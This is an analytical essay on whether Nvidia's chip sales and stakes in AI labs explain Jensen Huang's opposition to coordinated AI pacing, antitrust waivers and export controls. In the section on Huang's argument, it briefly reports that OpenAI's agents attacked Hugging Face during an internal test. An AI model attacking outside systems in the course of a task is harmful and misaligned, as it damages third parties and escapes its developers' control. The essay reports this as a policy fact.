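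### Why the labs might need an antitrust waiver

An agreement to limit AI progress could break American competition law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts regard a deal between competitors to produce less as one of the clearest examples. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, judges apply one of two tests. They treat some agreements as illegal without asking what harm they did, including any deal whose only purpose is to restrict output. A safety motive would probably not save such a deal. For other agreements, judges weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

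A joint promise by AI labs to slow down carries more antitrust risk than a joint fund for safety research that leaves each lab to set its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, gives only partial protection.

An antitrust waiver would remove some of this risk. Amodei wrote in a footnote that some forms of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Under the first option, officials could run the talks without granting anyone an exemption. Press reports mostly omitted that option, and Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the request only as a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

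Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust cases may deter labs from cooperating even where cooperation plainly helps, such as in testing each other's models. After Anthropic raised the possibility in June 2026 of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

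About a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported on 20 September that the plaintiffs had built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The complaint does not prove that a pact exists, but any talks about slowing down together would now take place while the companies are being sued.

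### What Huang said, day by day

Huang spoke on the subject at least five times in ten days. The first was on 14 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, where President Donald Trump phoned him during an interview. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told the audience that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". At one point Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir."

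Some coverage took this reply as a promise that nobody would slow AI down, but it is not clear what "that" referred to. *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) places the reply after Trump's claim that opposition to AI helps people who do not want America to succeed, possibly including China. A CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *Nvidias Huang diverges with CEOs of Anthropic, OpenAI on AI safety* (2026) connects it to Trump's complaint about people blocking data-centre construction. Nvidia would gain if either kind of opposition failed, but a promise to keep data centres going up would not be a promise to stop labs from pacing themselves.

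In the same interview, Huang praised the "great courage" of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously. Huang called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science". He also advised any lab whose leaders "feel that their company is out of control" to stop for a while or slow down.

Huang made that last remark on 14 September, which affects how one reads the others. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, dates it to August in the headline and presents Huang as having hardened over several weeks. But the article itself connects the remark to the summit at which Trump phoned, and Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, reported it on the day of the summit. The remark and the interview that Dina contrasts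 it with were four days apart.

Huang repeated the point on Tuesday 15 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, shortly after Amodei spoke there. He told the audience to "run as fast as you can" but to "take a pause" if the company was out of control or its product was not going to be safe, according to TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'* (2026). He said that safety was "job one" but also "an engineering problem", and called choosing between speed and safety "a false choice". He argued that the industry needed no new laws because market forces already reward companies for releasing products that work.

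Later he went further on CNBC. According to the Russian report *«Нам не нужны новые законы»* (2026), he called an antitrust exemption for labs "completely unnecessary" and said there were already plenty of laws.

Huang's best-known statement appeared on 18 September in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), which published part of an interview. Asked whether the United States should slow down and what that would mean for competition with China, he said, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. Free Press Journal also reports that he qualified this by saying Nvidia would never ship products before they were ready or deliver anything unsafe. That promise covers Nvidia's products, which are mostly chips, and gives little assurance about the safety of models that others train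 on them.

On 23 September the *New York Times* released a podcast in which Ezra Klein interviewed Huang. By then Nvidia was buying Hugging Face, the target of the July attack, for $13 billion, which gave Huang a new interest in the subject. CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* reports that he said labs asking for regulation should not also ask for relief from antitrust or product liability law. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had said that AI firms were asking for liability shields, but did not name any. Huang was open to new rules for particular products, such as self-driving taxis. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* quotes him as saying that "we have to shut the labs down" if they say they have no way to contain their experiments.

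Six days later Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of those measures would by itself reduce chip purchases. The accord is also voluntary and unenforceable in court, so Nvidia could sign it without giving up its objection to new laws.

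### How good is Huang's argument?

Huang argues that labs can prevent the harm themselves, because each lab knows more about its own model than any regulator does and nobody forces it to release one. If a lab releases something dangerous anyway, injured people can sue and prosecutors can bring charges. Huang told Klein that he did not accept that the American public was pushing labs to launch untested products. On this view, labs that ask for a waiver want permission to do jointly what each could already do alone.

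Altman nearly conceded the last point at Dreamforce. He criticised companies that say they will be responsible only if others are, and said of the duty to be safe, "There should be no qualifier on that."

The usual reply is that if one lab stops alone, it loses customers and staff to rivals that continue, so the danger remains and the careful lab has less influence over it. Amodei makes this argument when he writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Huang is right that a lab can choose to accept the loss, but following his advice would require every lab to act repeatedly against its own interest, with no assurance that others will do the same.

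Huang's rule about products also leaves out internal tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test, before anyone had decided to sell them. Customers never saw the agents, so they could not reject them as a bad product. Huang told Klein that labs unable to contain their internal experiments would have to close, which is a harsher remedy than any Amodei proposed in September. However, Huang did not say who would judge whether a lab had lost control. Amodei's embedded evaluators are one answer. Lawsuits are a weak substitute when the possible damage exceeds a company's assets, because the company could not pay in full.

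Huang's positions are easier to compare when set beside what each kind of restraint would do to Nvidia.

| Kind of restraint | Huang's position in September 2026 | Likely effect on Nvidia's chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| One lab pauses because it has lost control | In favour | Small, as long as other buyers are waiting |
| Labs slow down together under a waiver | Against | Large, if they agree to limit training compute |
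| A new general law on AI safety | Against | Depends on the law |
| New rules for a product such as a self-driving taxi | In favour if existing rules fall short | Small |
| Closing labs that cannot contain their experiments | In favour | Large, if it ever happened |

Huang mostly accepted restraints that would cost Nvidia little and rejected those that could cost it a lot. This is what we would expect if chip sales shaped his position, since other buyers are waiting for any chips that a single lab gives up. Closing labs is the exception, though he raised it as a hypothetical. A sincere belief that existing law is enough and that competitors should not make pacts would produce the same pattern, so his September statements alone don't show which explanation is right.

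Plenty of people with no chips to sell also rejected the waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, who write from the antitrust side, called the request a ruse by large AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that heavy rules would crush new companies while Anthropic and other established labs could afford to comply. Cohere, a Canadian lab that competes with much bigger ones, also objected to labs setting joint safety standards, according to Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*. (Nvidia is an investor in Cohere, so this objection is not wholly independent.)

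Amodei has interests too. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may lose little if everyone agrees to slow down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial races make the risks worse, but he doubts the industry should police itself.

### Huang's views before Nvidia owned much of any lab

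Nvidia opposed slowing AI development before it bought shares in AI labs, which suggests that the shares did not cause its opposition. In September 2023 William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told a US Senate subcommittee that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality". He also said that no company or country controlled a chokepoint in AI development, an argument against trying to restrain AI through chips. In February 2024, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that some people had an interest in frightening others about AI so that everyone would rely on them to build it. He made almost the same accusation in 2026, when he told a Goldman Sachs conference that creating a problem was a good way to create demand.

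Nvidia then had little money in AI labs. All of its equity investments, in labs and other companies, were worth $2.2 billion in July 2024. But its chip business was already large. Nvidia sold about $10 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to July 2023, which was most of its revenue, though roughly a tenth of what it sold in the quarter to October 2026.

Huang's dispute with Amodei also predates Nvidia's investment in Anthropic. In June 2025 he told reporters at the VivaTech conference in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, five months before Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In December 2025 Huang told lawmakers in Washington that separate AI rules in each state would slow progress, a visit that Reporter.gr's *Τραμπ* describes. He quarreled with Amodei again in September 2026, but Nvidia still bought $10 billion of Anthropic's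 shares that November, and there is no sign that the prospect of the money persuaded Amodei to drop the subject.

So Nvidia did not need shares in labs to oppose restraint. The shares may still have strengthened its opposition, but this is harder to test because the shares, the chip sales and the calls for a slowdown all grew at the same time. The proposals also changed. In 2023 campaigners asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, a proposal that Amodei himself now says made little sense.

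Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, which anyone can download and run. It wrote a letter about them in July 2026. Nvidia makes its own open models, called Nemotron, and it can sell chips to every company that runs an open model, while a closed model runs only where its owner allows. Limits on the strongest closed labs might push customers towards open models and help Nvidia. Limits on all powerful models would restrict open ones as well, and developers cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Huang's enthusiasm for open models therefore requires him to oppose only the kinds of pacing that would cover them.

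### Why did Google's lab take the other side?

Like Nvidia, Google both supplies chips to AI labs and invests in them, but in different proportions. At the November offering price, its Anthropic shares were worth about three times what Nvidia had invested in all the frontier labs, while Nvidia sells far more chips. If owning shares in a lab made a supplier oppose a slowdown, Google should have objected more loudly than Nvidia. Instead, Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Huang Shuns Need For AI Safety Regulations* (2026) reports that Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's proposal, although Miller says that Hassabis and the others endorsed variations of the plan and not necessarily the plan itself.

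This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that shares in AI labs explain the opposition. Hassabis speaks for a frontier lab, and the people who sell Google's chips to other companies might have answered differently. Google would also save money if the race for computing power slowed, because it is one of the largest buyers of data-centre equipment as well as a seller. A coordinated slowdown also might not hurt its shares in Anthropic much. Amodei promised that labs could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a shareholder who believed him would worry far more about one lab pausing alone than about all of them pausing together.

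Owning shares in an AI lab does not reliably turn people against slowing AI development. Lab founders Amodei and Musk own large amounts of their companies' stock and sell few if any AI chips, and both endorsed pacing in September.

The other suppliers would better show whether chip sales or stakes in AI labs explain opposition to pacing. AMD and Broadcom sell chips but own only 0.2% and 0.1% of Anthropic, so if their leaders took Huang's position, chip sales would be the likelier reason. Amazon is more like Google because it owns 14.6% of Anthropic and rents out its own Trainium chips, but it has no lab as prominent as DeepMind whose leaders could speak for it. Microsoft doesn't count as a supplier here because it buys far more AI chips than it supplies, but it held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. If Amazon opposed pacing and Microsoft supported it, the reason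 might be Amazon's chip business or the companies' stakes in different labs. Even if all six companies took public positions, there would be more possible explanations than companies to test them on.

### Political donations

Besides making public statements, a company that wanted to stop a slowdown could fund election campaigns. The best-known group that has done this is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It campaigns against separate state AI laws and supports a single national framework. Its founding backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, but no chip suppliers.

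Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so a gift from Nvidia, or from an executive personally, would appear in the filings. Nonprofits that run issue advertisements usually do not have to name their donors, so a supplier could have paid for a campaign through one without appearing in the filings. A donation to a candidate or party would not show that AI regulation was the reason for it.

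### Nvidia after Huang's resignation

Huang resigned after a personal scandal. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Once Called Colette Kress a 'Deer in the Headlights'* (2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief who replaced him, took over a company with the same chips on order, shares in labs and guarantees. If those explain Nvidia's opposition to a slowdown, a new leader should oppose it too, but the position might change if Huang's own beliefs explain it.

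Many people expected his departure to make a difference. Mint (2026) reported that the industry had lost one of its most powerful public advocates, just as voters in the midterm elections were backing candidates who wanted tighter controls on data centres. That expectation assumes that who speaks for Nvidia matters as well as what Nvidia owns.

In her first statement, Kress promised to carry on Nvidia's work and to serve its customers, partners, developers and shareholders. Harvey Jones, the new chairman, said he expected customer commitments and product plans to continue uninterrupted. Neither statement, as Observer quotes them, mentions pacing AI development. On the earnings call of 17 November, Kress said that demand was accelerating and that it was "business as usual". Investors asked mostly about Nvidia's guarantees, and she answered that it would keep offering them to strong customers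 that needed them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that appeared in Hindustan Times as *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge*.

One person told Reuters that under Kress, Nvidia would try "to build capital and make friends" in Washington instead of fighting over export controls as Huang had, according to Interaksyon's *Colette Kress, the CFO who challenged Jensen Huang's bets* (2026). This is a single anonymous forecast about tone, and Nvidia could hold the same position while arguing for it more politely.

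Another weakness of the test is that a leader also decides what goes on the balance sheet. Kress and her staff had clashed with Huang over investments in OpenAI and in smaller cloud companies, and Nvidia eventually cut a proposed $250 billion of support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio to $120 billion. Hindustan Times' *Before His Ouster, Jensen Huang Belittled the Executive Replacing Him* reports that when Nvidia began offering to guarantee customers' debts, Kress asked how it would choose the deals and value the guarantees. Under a more cautious chief, Nvidia's stakes and guarantees would probably shrink over a few years, so its interests would change along with its opinions. Only the first months, with the old deals still in place, could show the effect of the leader alone.

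Nvidia may not have had those months. On 17 November Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. Ten days later 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Jensen Huang's return at Nvidia spells trouble for Anthropic* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg podcast in which the columnist Parmy Olson discussed Huang's exit and return as Nvidia's boss. If that account is right, Kress was in charge for about two weeks, mostly occupied by an earnings report and the aftermath of the scandal. The ordinary corporate statements from that period cannot show whether Nvidia would have taken a different view of pacing without Huang.

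Amodei made a more specific proposal on 30 November, when he announced a second essay with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a blog post hostile to him, the government could block a lab from training a model internally as well as from releasing it. That power could reduce a lab's need for chips without any agreement between competitors, so Huang's objection to an antitrust waiver would not apply.

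## Do stakes in labs explain opposition to export controls?

A pause would hurt both a supplier's chip sales and its shares in labs, so a supplier's opposition to a pause does not show which interest matters more to it. Export controls that keep the best American chips out of China also hurt sales, but they can help the American labs a supplier part-owns, which face weaker rivals and may get chips that would have gone abroad. A supplier that cared mainly about its shares should therefore want the controls. Nvidia has campaigned against them for years, which suggests that sales in China mattered more to it, but only weakly, because it owned hardly any lab shares when the campaign began.

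### How the controls work

A seller needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to ship advanced AI chips to a restricted country. BIS presumes it will refuse applications for some chips and judges applications for others on their merits. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there depend on American tools and software.

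BIS ranks chips mainly by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Since October 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China, as have some weaker chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

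Nvidia responded to each set of limits by designing chips that fell just under them. The United States imposed its first broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later to catch those chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Nvidia then made the H20 for China, with a score of about 2,370.

### What Nvidia asked for and what it got

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and would have capped how many most countries could buy. Nvidia attacked it the same day. Microsoft and Oracle, which wanted to build data centres abroad, objected too. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. Huang told reporters that month that the controls on China had failed, and that Nvidia's share of the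 Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50%.

The administration began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and dropped its opposition three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales (Daily Sabah, *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*). Kress told investors that month that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if geopolitical obstacles cleared. The obstacles remained, and by late October licensed H20 sales had brought in only about $50 million, according to a summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing (Game Industry Library, 2025).

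In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, more than six times the H20's. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) says the decision came after Trump's October summit with Xi Jinping, while Observer says Huang's lobbying helped bring it about. Both may be true. The United States was negotiating a trade truce, and the payment gave Trump another reason to approve sales, so it is unclear how much Nvidia's lobbying contributed to the change.

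In January 2026, BIS issued a rule that let it consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By 11 May, the bureau had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about a quarter of the 3.44 million the companies had asked to ship, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). The bureau refused ByteDance and Alibaba more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

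China at first blocked imports of the approved H200 chips, and Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia then stopped the shipments, and Kress gave no reason, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but the administration had not agreed.

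The US government tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the older rules largely allowed. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. Dividing that by the H100's TPP gives about 760 chips, close to TechCrunch's figure of 750. Sellers also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The new rule also formally rescinded the diffusion rule, which had never been enforced.

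### What China is worth to Nvidia

Nvidia used to report sales by billing address, which revealed little about who used the chips. In the quarter to July 2025, it billed $10.1 billion to Singapore but said the goods almost always went elsewhere (Fortune, 2025). It now reports revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. The annual figures below come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of part of Nvidia's accounts, and the figures for private holdings come from Nvidia.

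| Period | Total revenue | From customers based in China | China's share | All private-company holdings at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $3.4 billion |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $22.3 billion |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $7.9 billion | 8% | $47.9 billion |

The holdings include private companies that are not AI labs, so they overstate Nvidia's financial stake in labs before 2026. The revenue figures overstate what export controls could cost Nvidia, because they include products the rules mostly don't restrict, such as graphics cards for games.

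The $7.9 billion is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony that hardly any H200s had reached China by mid-July. Some of it must have come from other products, and some may have come from Chinese companies buying chips for their data centres abroad. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips without licences, until BIS published guidance on 31 May. Trump officials dispute that there was a gap. If there was one, the rules on subsidiaries and rented chips may matter more to Nvidia's income than permission to ship H200s.

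### Shares against sales

Whether controls help or hurt a supplier depends on two amounts:

Net gain from controls = (value of lab shares × rise caused by controls) − (gross margin × sales to China × fraction not resold to others)

In early 2025, when Nvidia was fighting the diffusion rule and the H20 licence requirement, it had much more money at stake in sales to Chinese customers than in AI labs. Those sales brought in $25 billion a year, or $19 billion in gross profit at a margin of about 75%. All of Nvidia's private holdings, including companies that weren't labs, were worth $3.4 billion. If controls had doubled the value of those holdings, the gain would have offset less than a fifth of a year's lost gross profit from China.

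By July 2026, Nvidia's potential loss from export controls and its potential gain from lab stakes were closer in size. Sales to Chinese customers were running at about $32 billion a year, worth $24 billion in gross profit, and Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in labs. Its lab shares would have had to rise by almost half to offset a year's lost profit from all those customers. But demand exceeded supply, so Nvidia could have sold many of the chips to other buyers. If it had resold four-fifths of them, the loss would have been under $5 billion, which a rise of about 10% in its lab shares would have covered.

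OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so they compete with Chinese labs mainly in other countries, where cheap open models from China take some of their customers. If export controls added 10% to OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by weakening this competition, Nvidia's 3.5% stake would gain $3 billion, equal to about six weeks of its gross profit from Chinese customers. The size of any such effect is a guess, and the labs' values depend on much else.

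Nvidia did not change its position on export controls as its stakes in labs grew. Its private holdings rose from $3.8 billion in July 2025 to $42.3 billion in April 2026, including its $30 billion in OpenAI, and during those months it and AMD were applying for licences to ship millions of chips to China. AMD had almost no lab stakes at the time, and owned no Anthropic shares until November 2026, but it behaved the same way as Nvidia, as one would expect if both cared about sales.

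One objection is that this proves little about how stakes in labs affect a supplier's position on export controls. Nvidia formed its views on China and on a slowdown before it owned much of any lab, and companies rarely reverse a long campaign because one asset has grown. The stakes may have weakened its opposition without ending it. Clear evidence that stakes matter would require a supplier to gain a large stake in American labs, lose much of its Chinese business and then begin to support controls, and no supplier has done that.

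Nvidia also has an argument that does not depend on its own profits. It says American interests are best served if Chinese developers build on American chips. On its August 2025 earnings call, quoted by AlphaStreet, it said that America's technology "can be the world's standard if we race and compete globally". Developers write their programs for a particular company's chips and software, and moving them to another company's is slow and expensive. If Chinese labs keep using Nvidia's chips, then Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers earn less and have less to spend on catching up, and Washington can still cut supply later. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at Emarketer, told Daily Sabah that the restrictions were already "fueling domestic chipmaking in China".

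The argument for selling chips to China has two weak points. Beijing blocked H200 imports at first and discouraged purchases of the H20, so it does not seem willing to let its companies depend on American chips for long. Chips sold today also help Chinese labs immediately, while the benefit of slowing Huawei would take years to arrive. People who disagree about controls mostly disagree about which effect is larger. Because the argument also favours Nvidia's sales, we cannot tell from it whether Nvidia would make the same case without that incentive.

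### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, a bill from 2025, offers another way to test whether stakes in labs explain opposition to export controls. Before exporting an advanced chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo, a supplier would have had to certify that it had offered the chip to American buyers first and had no American orders waiting. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, both members of the Senate Banking Committee, championed the bill, and the Senate passed it as part of the annual defence bill in October 2025.

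The bill would have benefited shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic by putting the labs ahead of their Chinese rivals in the queue for chips. It would also have cost Nvidia few sales as long as American buyers were waiting, since they would have bought the chips that Chinese companies could not. Nvidia still opposed the bill, saying that the company never deprived American customers and that the bill solved a problem that did not exist. Huang said in December that it would do more damage than the diffusion rule.

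If Nvidia never kept Americans waiting, it could have signed the certificates and lost only time. Its opposition makes more sense if any waiting order would have counted. A supplier that is always sold out could then never export to China, however many chips it made. Nvidia would also have lost the power to decide which customers got scarce chips and on what terms. So Nvidia probably fought the bill less to protect that year's revenue than to stay in the Chinese market and keep control of its order book, and its stakes in labs explain neither motive.

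The bill's corporate supporters were mostly large buyers of Nvidia's chips. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft backed it publicly and Amazon's cloud business did so in private conversations with Senate staff. Anthropic, whose chief executive has repeatedly criticised chip sales to China, also supported it. Amazon and Microsoft owned large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, so their position fits the idea that shares in American labs make a company favour controls. It fits equally well with the two companies wanting the earlier access to chips that the bill would have given them. Google, whose stake in Anthropic was almost as large as Amazon's, had taken no public position.

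White House officials urged Congress to drop the measure. Congress left it out of the final defence bill in early December 2025, and Trump announced the H200 decision a day after negotiators published the text.

Other lawmakers soon proposed replacements. The SAFE Chips Act, from the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons, would make the Commerce Department refuse licences for 30 months for chips better than those China could already buy. The AI Overwatch Act, from the Republican Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would let Congress block individual sales, much as it can with major arms sales. His committee approved it by a wide margin in January 2026, and Congress was still considering it in late November. (A separate proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on where exported chips end up.)

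### What Nvidia spent on lobbying

In mandatory quarterly filings, Nvidia reported spending about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and several million dollars in 2025, the year of the diffusion rule, the H20 ban and the GAIN AI Act. The increase came before most of its investment in labs and coincided with decisions about where Nvidia could sell its chips.

The amount spent on lobbying does not help show whether Nvidia opposes export controls to protect its sales to Chinese customers or its investments in AI labs, because it is tiny compared with either. A lobbying budget of $5 million would be about 0.03% of Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers in the year to January 2026, and 0.01% of the nearly $50 billion Nvidia later invested in labs.

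Official lobbying totals also leave out much of what gives a company influence. Huang often dealt with Trump in person, which does not show up as a large expense. In December 2026, lawmakers asked him about a reported $25 million donation from Nvidia towards Trump's White House ballroom, far more than the company's declared lobbying spending in 2024. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that, according to Mast, Huang said the White House had solicited the money and that he considered it an "honor" to contribute. The donation came from a company that needed the president's approval to sell its chips abroad, but it is not evidence that Nvidia bought a decision.

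### Megaspeed and Huang's return

Controls also depend on sellers knowing where their chips go. Kahn (2026) reports in *The downfall of Jensen Huang, AI's $5.7 trillion man* that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The Justice Department is criminally investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

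The case came to involve Huang through his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive. The *New York Times* reported on 29 October 2026 that US officials had concluded she was passing information to Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry denied it, and Reuters could not reach her for comment. Nvidia's spokesman at first called Huang's contacts with her "not unusual or unexpected". Huang later said he had not believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset and does not think he gave her sensitive information. Trump lobbied for his return, and the board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. Huang denies that Trump pressured the board.

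Huang's account of chip smuggling to China has changed. In a November 2025 interview with Bloomberg, he said Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. US prosecutors later charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to send China about $2.5 billion of American technology, according to the Romanian report *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. On 1 December, Huang testified under oath to leaders of two House committees for nearly 12 hours behind closed doors. The Democrat Gregory Meeks said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China illegally. Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips to China,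 according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

The Justice and Commerce Departments said in a joint statement that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed in 2024 but could not recall when he heard about the list. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips. Lawmakers told reporters that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had contradicted Huang in his testimony on 2 December, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

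Whatever investigators find, the case shows that a supplier's sales can conflict with the controls even when the supplier breaks no law. Nvidia receives the full price for a chip that reaches China through a middleman, without making the 25% payment to the government or waiting for a licence. A supplier therefore profits from weak checks whether or not it knows where its chips end up. Owning shares in AI labs gives it a reason to oppose smuggling, which helps the labs' Chinese rivals, but Nvidia's shares were small while Megaspeed was buying.

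The scandal made Nvidia's position in Washington harder to defend. In his written statement to the House, Huang said that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Nvidia promised to hire a chief compliance officer and to make customers use software that tracks its chips. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to a list of companies that cannot buy advanced American technology without a licence. These steps concern enforcement, and Huang could accept them and still ask to sell more chips to China legally.

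The November rule on data centres probably did not result from the scandal, although it came four days after Huang resigned. Officials are unlikely to have written such a detailed rule in four days, and BIS had already tightened its guidance on Chinese subsidiaries in May. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, which suggests that the pressure came from outside the Commerce Department.

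Opposition to selling China advanced chips is now bipartisan, unlike support for slowing AI at home. Warren wants to rein in AI development generally, but she told the Senate hearing that she had not met a single American, whatever their view of AI regulation, who thought China's military should be able to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, told Huang that the door to China "must be slammed shut". Huang still has Trump's support, and Trump can approve sales that most of Congress dislikes unless Congress passes something like Mast's bill. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Meeks plans public hearings with other Nvidia executives, board members and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

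## Does supplier finance make it harder for a lab to slow down?

Supplier finance makes slowing down harder mainly because it lets labs sign bigger and longer contracts for computing power than their own credit would allow. Many of these are *take-or-pay contracts*, under which a lab that paused training would still have to pay for the capacity it had reserved. Suppliers' shares in labs matter less and may even make it easier for a lab to slow down, because a lab doesn't have to repay money it raised by selling shares.

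Companies have published some of the terms in filings or announcements. Others come from press reports citing unnamed sources, and a few are only inferred from how two parts of a deal fit together.

| Arrangement | How the terms are known | What a pause in training would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as it installed chips | Published, but never became a final contract | Would have held up the payments |
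| AMD's warrant for OpenAI | Published | Delays OpenAI's shares if it installs fewer AMD chips |
| Anthropic's purchases from Microsoft, announced with investments by Microsoft and Nvidia | Both halves published; that one was the price of the other is inferred | Nothing: Anthropic still owes the money |
| Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus | Signed and published, with parts blacked out | Nothing, unless OpenAI stops paying |
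| Financing for OpenAI's chip purchases | Reported talks | Any loan repayments would continue |
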